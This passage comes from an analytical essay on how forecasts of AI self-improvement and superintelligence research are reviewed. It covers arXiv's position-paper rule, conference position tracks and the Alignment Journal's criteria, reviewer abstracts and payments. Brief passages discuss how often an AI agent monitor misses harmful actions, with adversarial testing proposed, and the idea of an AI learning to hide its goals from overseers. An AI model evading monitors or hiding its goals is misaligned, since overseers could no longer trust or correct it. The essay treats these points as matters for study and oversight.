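The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are very uncertain. The earlier work covered three areas of software, and the 90% ranges for r are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1. If r were 0.73 and β stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last. The calculation also assumes full automation and doesn't account for shortages of computing power and data.

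Chan and colleagues explain most of these problems themselves. They warn that past gains from better software may partly have come from more computing power, which would make r too high, and that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. They also admit that their equation predicts infinite progress in finite time. *AI 2027* used a curve with the same fault and did not deal with it properly until critics complained. The September paper is better in this respect, and it improved on *AI 2027* without a journal's help.

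The estimate of the AI workforce needs similar care. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text) a day. They divide this by the half a million tokens that a model used on research tasks of up to eight hours, which gives a workforce of about 20 million. They allow for a tenfold error either way, so their range is 2 million to 200 million. But they assume that a future AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's models. If it cost a hundred times as much, the central estimate would fall to 200,000.

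### What the economists found

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine economists, reached a more cautious conclusion about the present. It represented AI progress as a network of causes, some of which form feedback loops, and multiplied the elasticities in each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

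Suppose, for illustration, that making AI 1% better increases useful research by 0.5%, and that 1% more research makes AI 0.8% better. The product of 0.5 and 0.8 is 0.4, so an initial gain of 10% leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and so on, for a total of less than 17%. If the product were 1.2, each gain would be larger than the last. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration without outside help, though they seemed to be getting stronger.

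The two papers don't contradict each other, because Chan and colleagues calculated what might happen after full automation, while Cunningham and colleagues asked about today's feedback. A minister choosing precautions needs both answers, since the second gives some idea of how much time is left. The papers are not independent checks, because Tom Cunningham and one of his co-authors commented on Chan and colleagues' September paper, and another co-author had helped produce the estimates of λ and β that it used.

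The economists were also open about how much review their work had received. In July, two of them discussed it in a note published by METR (2026), which carried a notice that such notes are unpolished and get less review than METR's research posts. They have since revised the paper, and the September version links to the latest text. Chan and colleagues cite the July version, so anyone checking the citation needs that draft.

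### Many experts and one synthesis

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Bengio, is a different kind of check. It summarises existing research on what AI can do and what risks it poses. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 governments and international bodies and other outside experts comment on drafts. Governments agreed to support such a report at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, partly on the model of the UN's climate assessments.

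The chair and the writers decide what the AI report says. Governments have more power over climate assessments, because their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This makes it hard for a government to disown the summary later, but it also lets officials bargain over the wording. The AI report avoids this bargaining, but its readers have to trust the judgement of the chair, who also signed the September paper. Five of the chair's co-authors on that paper also contributed to the report.

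Its list of more than 90 contributors also includes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who have argued that AI is a normal technology and will spread slowly. The report describes such differences of opinion. The first full edition, published in January 2025, explained that some experts thought a loss of human control over AI implausible, others thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This is more informative than a journal's acceptance, which doesn't show disagreement among the referees. But the report doesn't specify how many experts held each view or which evidence divided them.

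CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, took a similar approach on a smaller scale at a workshop in July 2025. According to its report, some observers see AI's growing role in research as a sign of full automation to come, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. A paper with 22 signatories has to leave out anyone who takes the second view.

A synthesis cannot be more reliable than the research it covers. Reviewers can notice that a claim rests on one company's figures, but they cannot inspect the company's records. A yearly report was also too slow to keep up with the field, so in late 2025 the team started publishing shorter updates.

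### An estimate that would not wait

METR's work on time horizons shows how a delay can leave readers with outdated figures. METR posted the original paper, with its headline doubling time of seven months, in March 2025, and NeurIPS accepted it that September. By January 2026 METR had revised its tasks and figures, and put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. In June Anthropic used four months, and in September Chan and colleagues used three.

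The choice greatly affects forecasts. The table starts from 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview in March 2026, and extends the horizon to June 2028.

| Doubling time | Horizon in June 2028, in working time |
|---|---|
| 7 months | about 6 weeks |
| 4 months | about 10 months |
| 3 months | about 4 years |

Based on the recent trend, Chan and colleagues expect AI to manage tasks lasting "several months" by mid-2028. If task length doubled strictly every three months, AI would be able to manage far longer tasks by then.

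Referees could have told METR whether it had chosen suitable tasks, timed people fairly and fitted the curve properly. That advice would still be useful, because METR still uses much the same method. The seven-month figure went out of date much faster. The original paper reported a faster rate for 2024 and 2025, but that rate rested on so few data points that a careful referee would probably have recommended the longer series, which turned out to predict the following year less accurately.

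The delay would have been worse for Anthropic's claims, because Claude's role in research was changing quickly. The share of research that Claude led rose from less than 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. The June essay would have appeared in March 2027 if a journal had taken nine months to publish it.

### Checking claims at the source

Fast progress is also a reason for more checking. When a technology changes slowly, later evidence can correct a mistaken claim before much depends on it. If progress is as fast as these authors fear, governments may have to act within months on figures that only the companies have seen. An exaggerated figure could lead to needless restrictions, and a falsely reassuring one could do far more harm. Companies also have reasons to skew their figures upward to attract investors or downward to avoid regulation.

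Most of the delay comes from waiting for a manuscript and then for referees, and an independent check needs neither. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments require companies to report how much of their research is automated, and that governments consider placing outside auditors inside the companies. They compare these auditors to the inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants. An auditor could pick a hundred tasks from Anthropic's index, read the records and rate them again within days. Somebody would still have to judge whether the index measures anything important, which is closer to a referee's job. Chan and colleagues also warn that a government could misuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except one it favours.

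According to Ghaffary, Anthropic has said it will admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its employees'. This would answer many of the objections to its index, but evaluators who need a company's permission have less freedom than inspectors with a legal right to enter.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes going further for claims that an AI system is safe. Researchers would examine every such claim as though it were false, and independent teams would try to disprove it before anyone relied on it. The evidence would have to be stronger where a failure would be worse or harder to reverse.

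Navaie also checked ten papers on AI alignment for independent verification. None cited an outside replication, audit or attempt to break its central claim, although nine discussed their limitations. With only ten papers, the true share with independent verification could be as high as 28%, and Navaie classified all the papers himself. In a separate audit of eight papers, scores under his proposed rules agreed well (0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), which suggests that people can apply the rules consistently. Nobody has yet shown that claims that follow the rules are more often true.

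According to Anthropic figures reported by Mint, a monitor checked more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The block rate doesn't measure how many harmful decisions the monitor missed. It may have missed none, but if one decision in 10,000 was harmful, it missed at least 79% of about 100,000. An outside team could test for such misses in an adversarial review by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor stopped, much as researchers tested medical referees by planting errors in papers.

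## Acceptance rules for arguments without experiments: arXiv, position tracks and the Alignment Journal

A conceptual argument about superintelligence has no records for an auditor to check, so anyone who publishes such arguments has to decide what a good one looks like. Several venues have recently put their criteria in writing. On 31 October 2025 arXiv, the preprint server that most AI researchers use, announced that its computer science category would now consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. Review articles summarise existing research, while position papers argue for a view and do not mainly report new results.

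### arXiv's filter

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with advanced degrees in their subjects. They check that a submission is scholarly, original and in the right category, but they do not referee it. According to 404 Media, arXiv said that AI tools had made papers without new results fast and easy to write, and that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month. It described the poor ones as "little more than annotated bibliographies". arXiv cannot afford to check quality in depth itself, The Decoder adds, so it now relies on other people's referees. Most of these complaints concern review articles. A bad essay on superintelligence is rarely an annotated bibliography, though a language model can write one just as quickly.

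The rule set out in *Attention Authors* (2025) applies to review articles and position papers in computer science. Research papers can still appear before peer review, including those about the social effects of technology. 404 Media corrected a story that had given the impression that arXiv was refusing computer science papers still under review. The rule is also not formally new. arXiv's *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces and proposals for future research among the content it typically does not accept, and HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* explains that moderators used to accept review articles and position papers at their discretion. Other subject categories may adopt the same rule if they face a similar surge in submissions.

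Moderators now have to decide which papers are position papers. Carlsmith argues for a view in his report on power-seeking AI, but he also estimates six probabilities, so a moderator could reasonably classify the report either way. An author can exploit this ambiguity by adding a small model to an essay, which makes it look more like research without improving the argument.

For honest authors, the main drawback is delay. According to the Stanford Digital Repository, Stanford authors can post such papers there immediately and get a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. But papers posted there won't appear where most AI researchers look for new work. Authors without a university affiliation can use a website or a forum.

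They may also lose some prestige. A commentator in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* says that in AI a complete paper on arXiv can confer status, as acceptance by a journal or conference traditionally does. If so, arXiv has taken away a status that its moderators had no basis for giving, since they had not judged whether the arguments were sound.

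arXiv has since tightened its rules for every kind of paper. In July 2026 CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who submit unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension. On 1 October arXiv introduced a new limit on submissions as a stopgap, and each author may now submit two new papers a month. According to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. The previous doubling had taken eight years.

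A limit on how many papers each person can submit suits this problem better than a rule about position papers, because it will restrict someone who uses AI to produce ten papers a month without affecting someone who has spent a year on one argument.

### Position tracks at conferences

A position paper can meet arXiv's requirement by getting into a conference that reviews such papers. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) opened a position track in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. The organisers ask reviewers to judge whether a paper takes a clear position on a question that matters to the field and supports it well, even if the reviewers disagree with that position. Papers must also discuss opposing views. Wolfgang Schwarz took a similar approach when he refereed *Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the theory was wrong but did not treat that as a reason to reject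 the paper.

Papers about very advanced AI have passed this kind of review. In 2024 ICML accepted *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, which argues that a superhuman AI must be able to keep producing things that are new and learnable. A year later it accepted a paper urging researchers to stop treating artificial general intelligence as the field's guiding goal. Reviewers may accept papers they disagree with, so acceptance suggests that an argument is worth reading but is only weak evidence that it is correct.

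Verdicts on position papers are unlikely to be very consistent. Neither NeurIPS experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions included position papers, but the 2014 committees agreed poorly about originality, which reviewers of position papers routinely have to judge.

Under arXiv's rule, conference deadlines can delay a paper for months. Suppose two conferences with position tracks have deadlines six months apart, and each takes four months to decide. An author who finishes a paper at a random time will wait an average of seven months for a decision, including three for the next deadline. arXiv will consider the paper only after that, and if the first conference rejects it, the author has to start again with the second.

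### Precise enough to be wrong

The founders of the Alignment Journal announced it in early 2026. They wanted a venue without yearly deadlines. The journal's stated aim is to clarify and address the challenges of designing "a superintelligent AI that is aligned with human values". The managing editors, Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, run its operations, and a board of eight senior editors makes the scholarly decisions. The board includes Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe and Vanessa Kosoy, a former research associate at MIRI. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, who helped Open Philanthropy assess MIRI's papers in 2016, and Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist who works on AI safety at OpenAI. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave additional money, and NTT Research provided in-kind support.

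The first of the journal's three main criteria is correctness, which means that an article's claims "must be worthy of belief". Proofs must be true, arguments must be sound, and authors must give serious caveats the prominence they deserve, in the abstract if necessary. Under this rule, Anthropic could hardly have used only a footnote to report the test in which its models won only about 20% of the comparisons with researchers.

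The second criterion, insight, requires an article to advance the principled understanding of intelligent systems. A higher benchmark score generally doesn't count, but a good synthesis of known results can. Under the third criterion, value, the article should be the most valuable thing at least some alignment researchers could read now, so even a correct paper can fail.

The criteria of correctness and value help readers decide what to believe and what to read, but none of the journal's criteria concerns what to do. For now the journal is also unlikely to review papers on AI governance or AI's effects on society. The September paper in which Chan and colleagues advised governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion would probably have to go elsewhere.

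Every submission has to make a claim that would still matter without any particular model, dataset or benchmark. Theorems and formal frameworks qualify, and so does "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal doesn't explain this phrase, but one reasonable test is whether a critic could describe a counterexample that the author would have to accept. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion passes this test, because a series of machines in which each gain is half the previous one is such a counterexample.

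Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* does worse on this test, because a defender can answer an objection to one sense of "extrapolating" by switching to the other.

Speculative work can meet this standard more easily than it can meet a demand for experiments, but a precise claim can still have little support. *AI 2027* includes a curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last. The curve was precise enough for critics to attack, but its authors admitted that they had not fully developed their reasons for it.

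The standard also excludes early-stage ideas. Someone asked the organisers whether they would consider very speculative philosophy that was not yet clear even to its author. One organiser replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new technical journal, since seeming even slightly soft could hurt it, but that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that matters. Good created his anthology of half-baked ideas for work like this, and the Alignment Forum still publishes some of it.

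Editors will turn down some kinds of paper without sending them to reviewers:

- benchmark and dataset papers
- tests of what AI systems can do, or tend to do, that bring no theoretical or conceptual advance
- reports of what researchers found inside a model, with no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- unprincipled training techniques that the authors judge mainly by performance
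- attacks on AI systems, and defences against them, that do not engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

The second item would probably rule out METR's paper on time horizons, although forecasters rely on it more than on almost any theorem. The founders would answer that machine-learning conferences already review such papers, as NeurIPS did with METR's. They want to serve authors whose work the conferences handle badly, and they particularly welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea when the reason for the failure is clear.

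The Alignment Journal also requires every submission to be on arXiv or one of four other preprint repositories, but it makes an exception for types of paper that the appropriate repository does not allow. Without this exception, a computer science position paper might be impossible to submit, because arXiv requires such papers to be accepted before it will post them. Authors have to explain the problem in a note to the editor.

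### A theorem, a forecast and a scenario

MIRI's *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, which is about learning from answers that arrive late, is an example of a paper that presents a theorem. If it were a new manuscript, its authors could post it on arXiv without peer review because it reports a new result. It would not suit a position track, but they could submit it to the Alignment Journal, which covers learning theory and uncertainty. If a reviewer noticed the gap in its proof, the authors would have to repair it. The value criterion might be harder to satisfy, because an editor who shared the doubts of Open Philanthropy's advisers about MIRI's research might say that other papers were more worth alignment researchers' time.

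The supplement to *AI 2027* that forecast a date for a superhuman coder contains a new model, so arXiv's moderators could treat it as research. The Alignment Journal would almost certainly decline it, because the date could not be derived without METR's measurements. Some of the supplement's reasoning does not depend on those measurements, including the argument that doublings must eventually get shorter. An author could submit that argument alone and state the conditions under which it holds. That paper would be eligible, but it would omit the date, which is what most readers of a forecast want to know.

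The scenario in *AI 2027* does not fit any of these venues in its present form. It reports no research result for arXiv and does not argue for a view, as a position paper should. The Alignment Journal requires a general claim, but a story about a fictional company could be wrong about every event without refuting one. One step from the story could be defended in a separate paper. That paper might argue that an AI will learn to hide its goals if its training rewards it for pleasing its overseers, and state the conditions under which this should happen. A position track could consider it, and so could the journal if the conditions were precise enough. The reviewers would not have judged whether the whole sequence of events was plausible, or whether the story helps people prepare.

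### A second abstract

*An Alignment Journal* (Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, April 2026) sets out the founders' plans for the journal. Their most unusual idea is to publish a "reviewer abstract" with each accepted paper. One of the reviewers would write one to three paragraphs on the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and on who would benefit from reading it. The organisers had already tried this in the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on AI alignment. They told reviewers to describe any deficiency explicitly instead of just calling something weak.

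Aryeh Brill's paper for ODYSSEY, *A Model for Scaling Laws of General Intelligence*, shows how much a reviewer abstract can add. In the paper's abstract, Brill says that general capabilities emerge abruptly once a model reaches a certain size. In the reviewer abstract, Rif A. Saurous points out that nothing in Brill's mathematical model is learned and that the paper does not explain why many general circuits suddenly appear. He also writes that it remains unclear how far to believe that this is a good model of general intelligence. If the editors had published only Brill's abstract, someone looking for evidence of sudden jumps in AI ability could easily have cited the paper without knowing about these doubts.

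Abram Demski's paper was about updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory. He proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that follows the theory would not prefer to modify itself. His reviewer, Daniel Alexander Herrmann, warned that the theorems rely on strong assumptions. He added that the framework treats copies of an agent in a way that suits updateless theories better than their rivals, so it is less useful for choosing between them. Schwarz had made a similar complaint about functional decision theory.

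Authors do not have to endorse the reviewer abstract. They can ask for changes and withdraw the paper if they don't get them. The organisers had worried about conflict at ODYSSEY but saw very little, perhaps because the abstracts were fair or because reviewers softened them to avoid an argument. Rejected papers get no reviewer abstract, although many will still be available as preprints, and their readers may need a warning more than readers of accepted papers do.

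The April plan would also make review partly confidential. Reviewers would know the authors' names, but the authors would not know theirs during the review, and the discussion would be private. The journal would normally name the reviewers of papers it accepted. Reviewers of rejected papers would stay anonymous, but the authors could publish the discussion so that outsiders could judge whether the objections were fair. Outsiders could not do this for *Democratising Risk*.

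This arrangement would give reviewers a reason to be cautious. If a reviewer recommends a paper that turns out to be badly wrong, their name may appear beside it, but only the editors will know if they block a good one, which Riedel and colleagues admit could happen. Unusual papers are the riskiest to recommend, so the journal could end up with the conservatism its founders dislike in other journals.

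The Alignment Journal tentatively plans to let authors, editors and reviewers use AI freely, as long as reviewers disclose it. ICML is stricter, and in 2026 it assigned each paper either to reviewers who could not use language models or to reviewers who could use them only to understand papers and polish their prose. The journal may also buy AI-written reports for about $30 each. Reviewers would see these only after submitting their own reports, so that they would not influence the reviewers' first opinion.

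### What a review would earn

Referees usually work for nothing. The Alignment Journal intends to pay them, most likely between $500 and $2,000 a review, and proposed this schedule as a starting point:

- $100, plus $20 for each page outside the appendices
- twice that amount if the review is excellent
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the reviewer abstract

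A reviewer would earn $600 ($100 + $400 + $100) for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered in three weeks. An excellent review of the same paper would pay $1,000 before bonuses, or $1,500 in total if the reviewer delivered it in two weeks and also wrote the reviewer abstract.

These rates would reward speed more than care for short papers. The basic fee for a six-page paper is $220, so an excellent review delivered on the deadline would earn $440, while a standard review delivered after one week would earn $520. The excellent review would earn more only if the paper were longer than ten pages. The editors could solve this by doubling the speed bonus for excellent reviews and cancelling it for poor ones.

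Another flaw is that the $300 bonus gives reviewers who hope to write the reviewer abstract a financial reason to recommend acceptance, because only accepted papers have one. If a paper has three reviewers and each is equally likely to get the job, acceptance is worth an average of $100 to each. This incentive is small, but it works against the caution that comes from publishing reviewers' names. The journal could remove it by also paying someone to summarise the reviews of rejected papers.

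Riedel and colleagues think about $3,000 a paper is a reasonable amount to spend on reviewers. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, so review would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. That is good value if review catches a false theorem before other researchers spend months building on it, but poor value if paid reviewers miss as many errors as the unpaid referees did in the medical experiments.

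### The ODYSSEY pilot

The organisers' experience comes from two small conferences. The first, ILIAD, brought about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. Its proceedings contained nine papers and took more than eight months to appear, which the organisers called "silly" in *Proceedings of ILIAD*. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review two others, chosen at random, so reviewers often judged work outside their expertise.

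They gave more attention to reviewers at ODYSSEY the following year. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the reviewer abstract. They estimated the cost at about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the abstract. The $300 average implies that they expected to rate about half of the useful reviews as excellent.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to continue the discussion after the conference. The organisers suggested the journal might therefore pay for the speed or quality of the whole exchange. They acknowledged that the conference deadline, rather than the money, may have made the first reports prompt. By April 2026 they had not yet paid or surveyed the reviewers.

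The pilot shows that alignment researchers will write reviews and reviewer abstracts on these terms. It provides little evidence on whether payment improves reviews, because it had no unpaid comparison group and nobody measured how many errors reviewers caught. The journal could test this by offering the quality bonus to a random half of its reviewers and, with the authors' consent, planting a few errors in the manuscripts.

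### Whether outsiders will trust it

The founders argue that alignment research has no good publication venue. Traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the subject, machine-learning conferences put too much weight on short-term performance, and forum readers examine a few popular posts closely while neglecting the rest. *Proceedings of ILIAD* adds that some academics consider alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers consider academics slow, timid and too impressed by credentials. The organisers see a lot of truth in both complaints. A journal that made the two groups read each other's work could help with both.

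Payment could make this harder. The founders worry that other academics will see the scheme as "just another way for researchers to pocket philanthropic money". Editors might overpay their friends, and reviewers who got less than they expected might suspect that a negative report had reduced their pay. Some government employees and foreign students could not accept payment, though the journal would let them direct it to a charity. Money can also weaken people's willingness to act out of duty. The founders mention a study of Israeli day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

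The founders' plans deal with some of these conflicts. The senior editors decide on papers and can remove one another, and an adviser can hear complaints against them. But in April the founders had not settled their conflict-of-interest policy, which matters in such a small field. Scott Aaronson, for example, co-wrote one of the ODYSSEY papers and was an early member of the journal's advisory board. An anonymous reviewer still called that paper's main result useful but "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", which is some evidence that reviewers there felt free to criticise well-known people.

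Shared beliefs may be a greater problem than money. Like the editors of earlier journals run by transhumanists, the people who run the Alignment Journal think its subject is important. A researcher who considers superintelligence a confused idea has little reason to join them. The board includes people from established fields such as statistics and neuroscience, but a mathematician can check a theorem about superintelligent agents without asking whether such agents are likely to exist.

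The editors have two ways to find more sceptical reviewers. They plan to use AI to search for experts with no links to alignment researchers through citations or colleagues. They also list papers under review on the journal's website, where anyone can volunteer to review one. The volunteers may mostly be enthusiasts, but they could include a critic such as Thorstad. If enough reviewers sign their abstracts, readers will see whether the editors ever choose people like him.

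Outsiders cannot yet judge the Alignment Journal's decisions. The organisers had said they would take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. In early September the journal was still inviting selected authors to submit, and it planned to open submissions to everyone in October. It is unconfirmed whether submissions have opened to everyone or whether the editors have accepted a paper. The editors hope to eventually publish papers about a month after submission.
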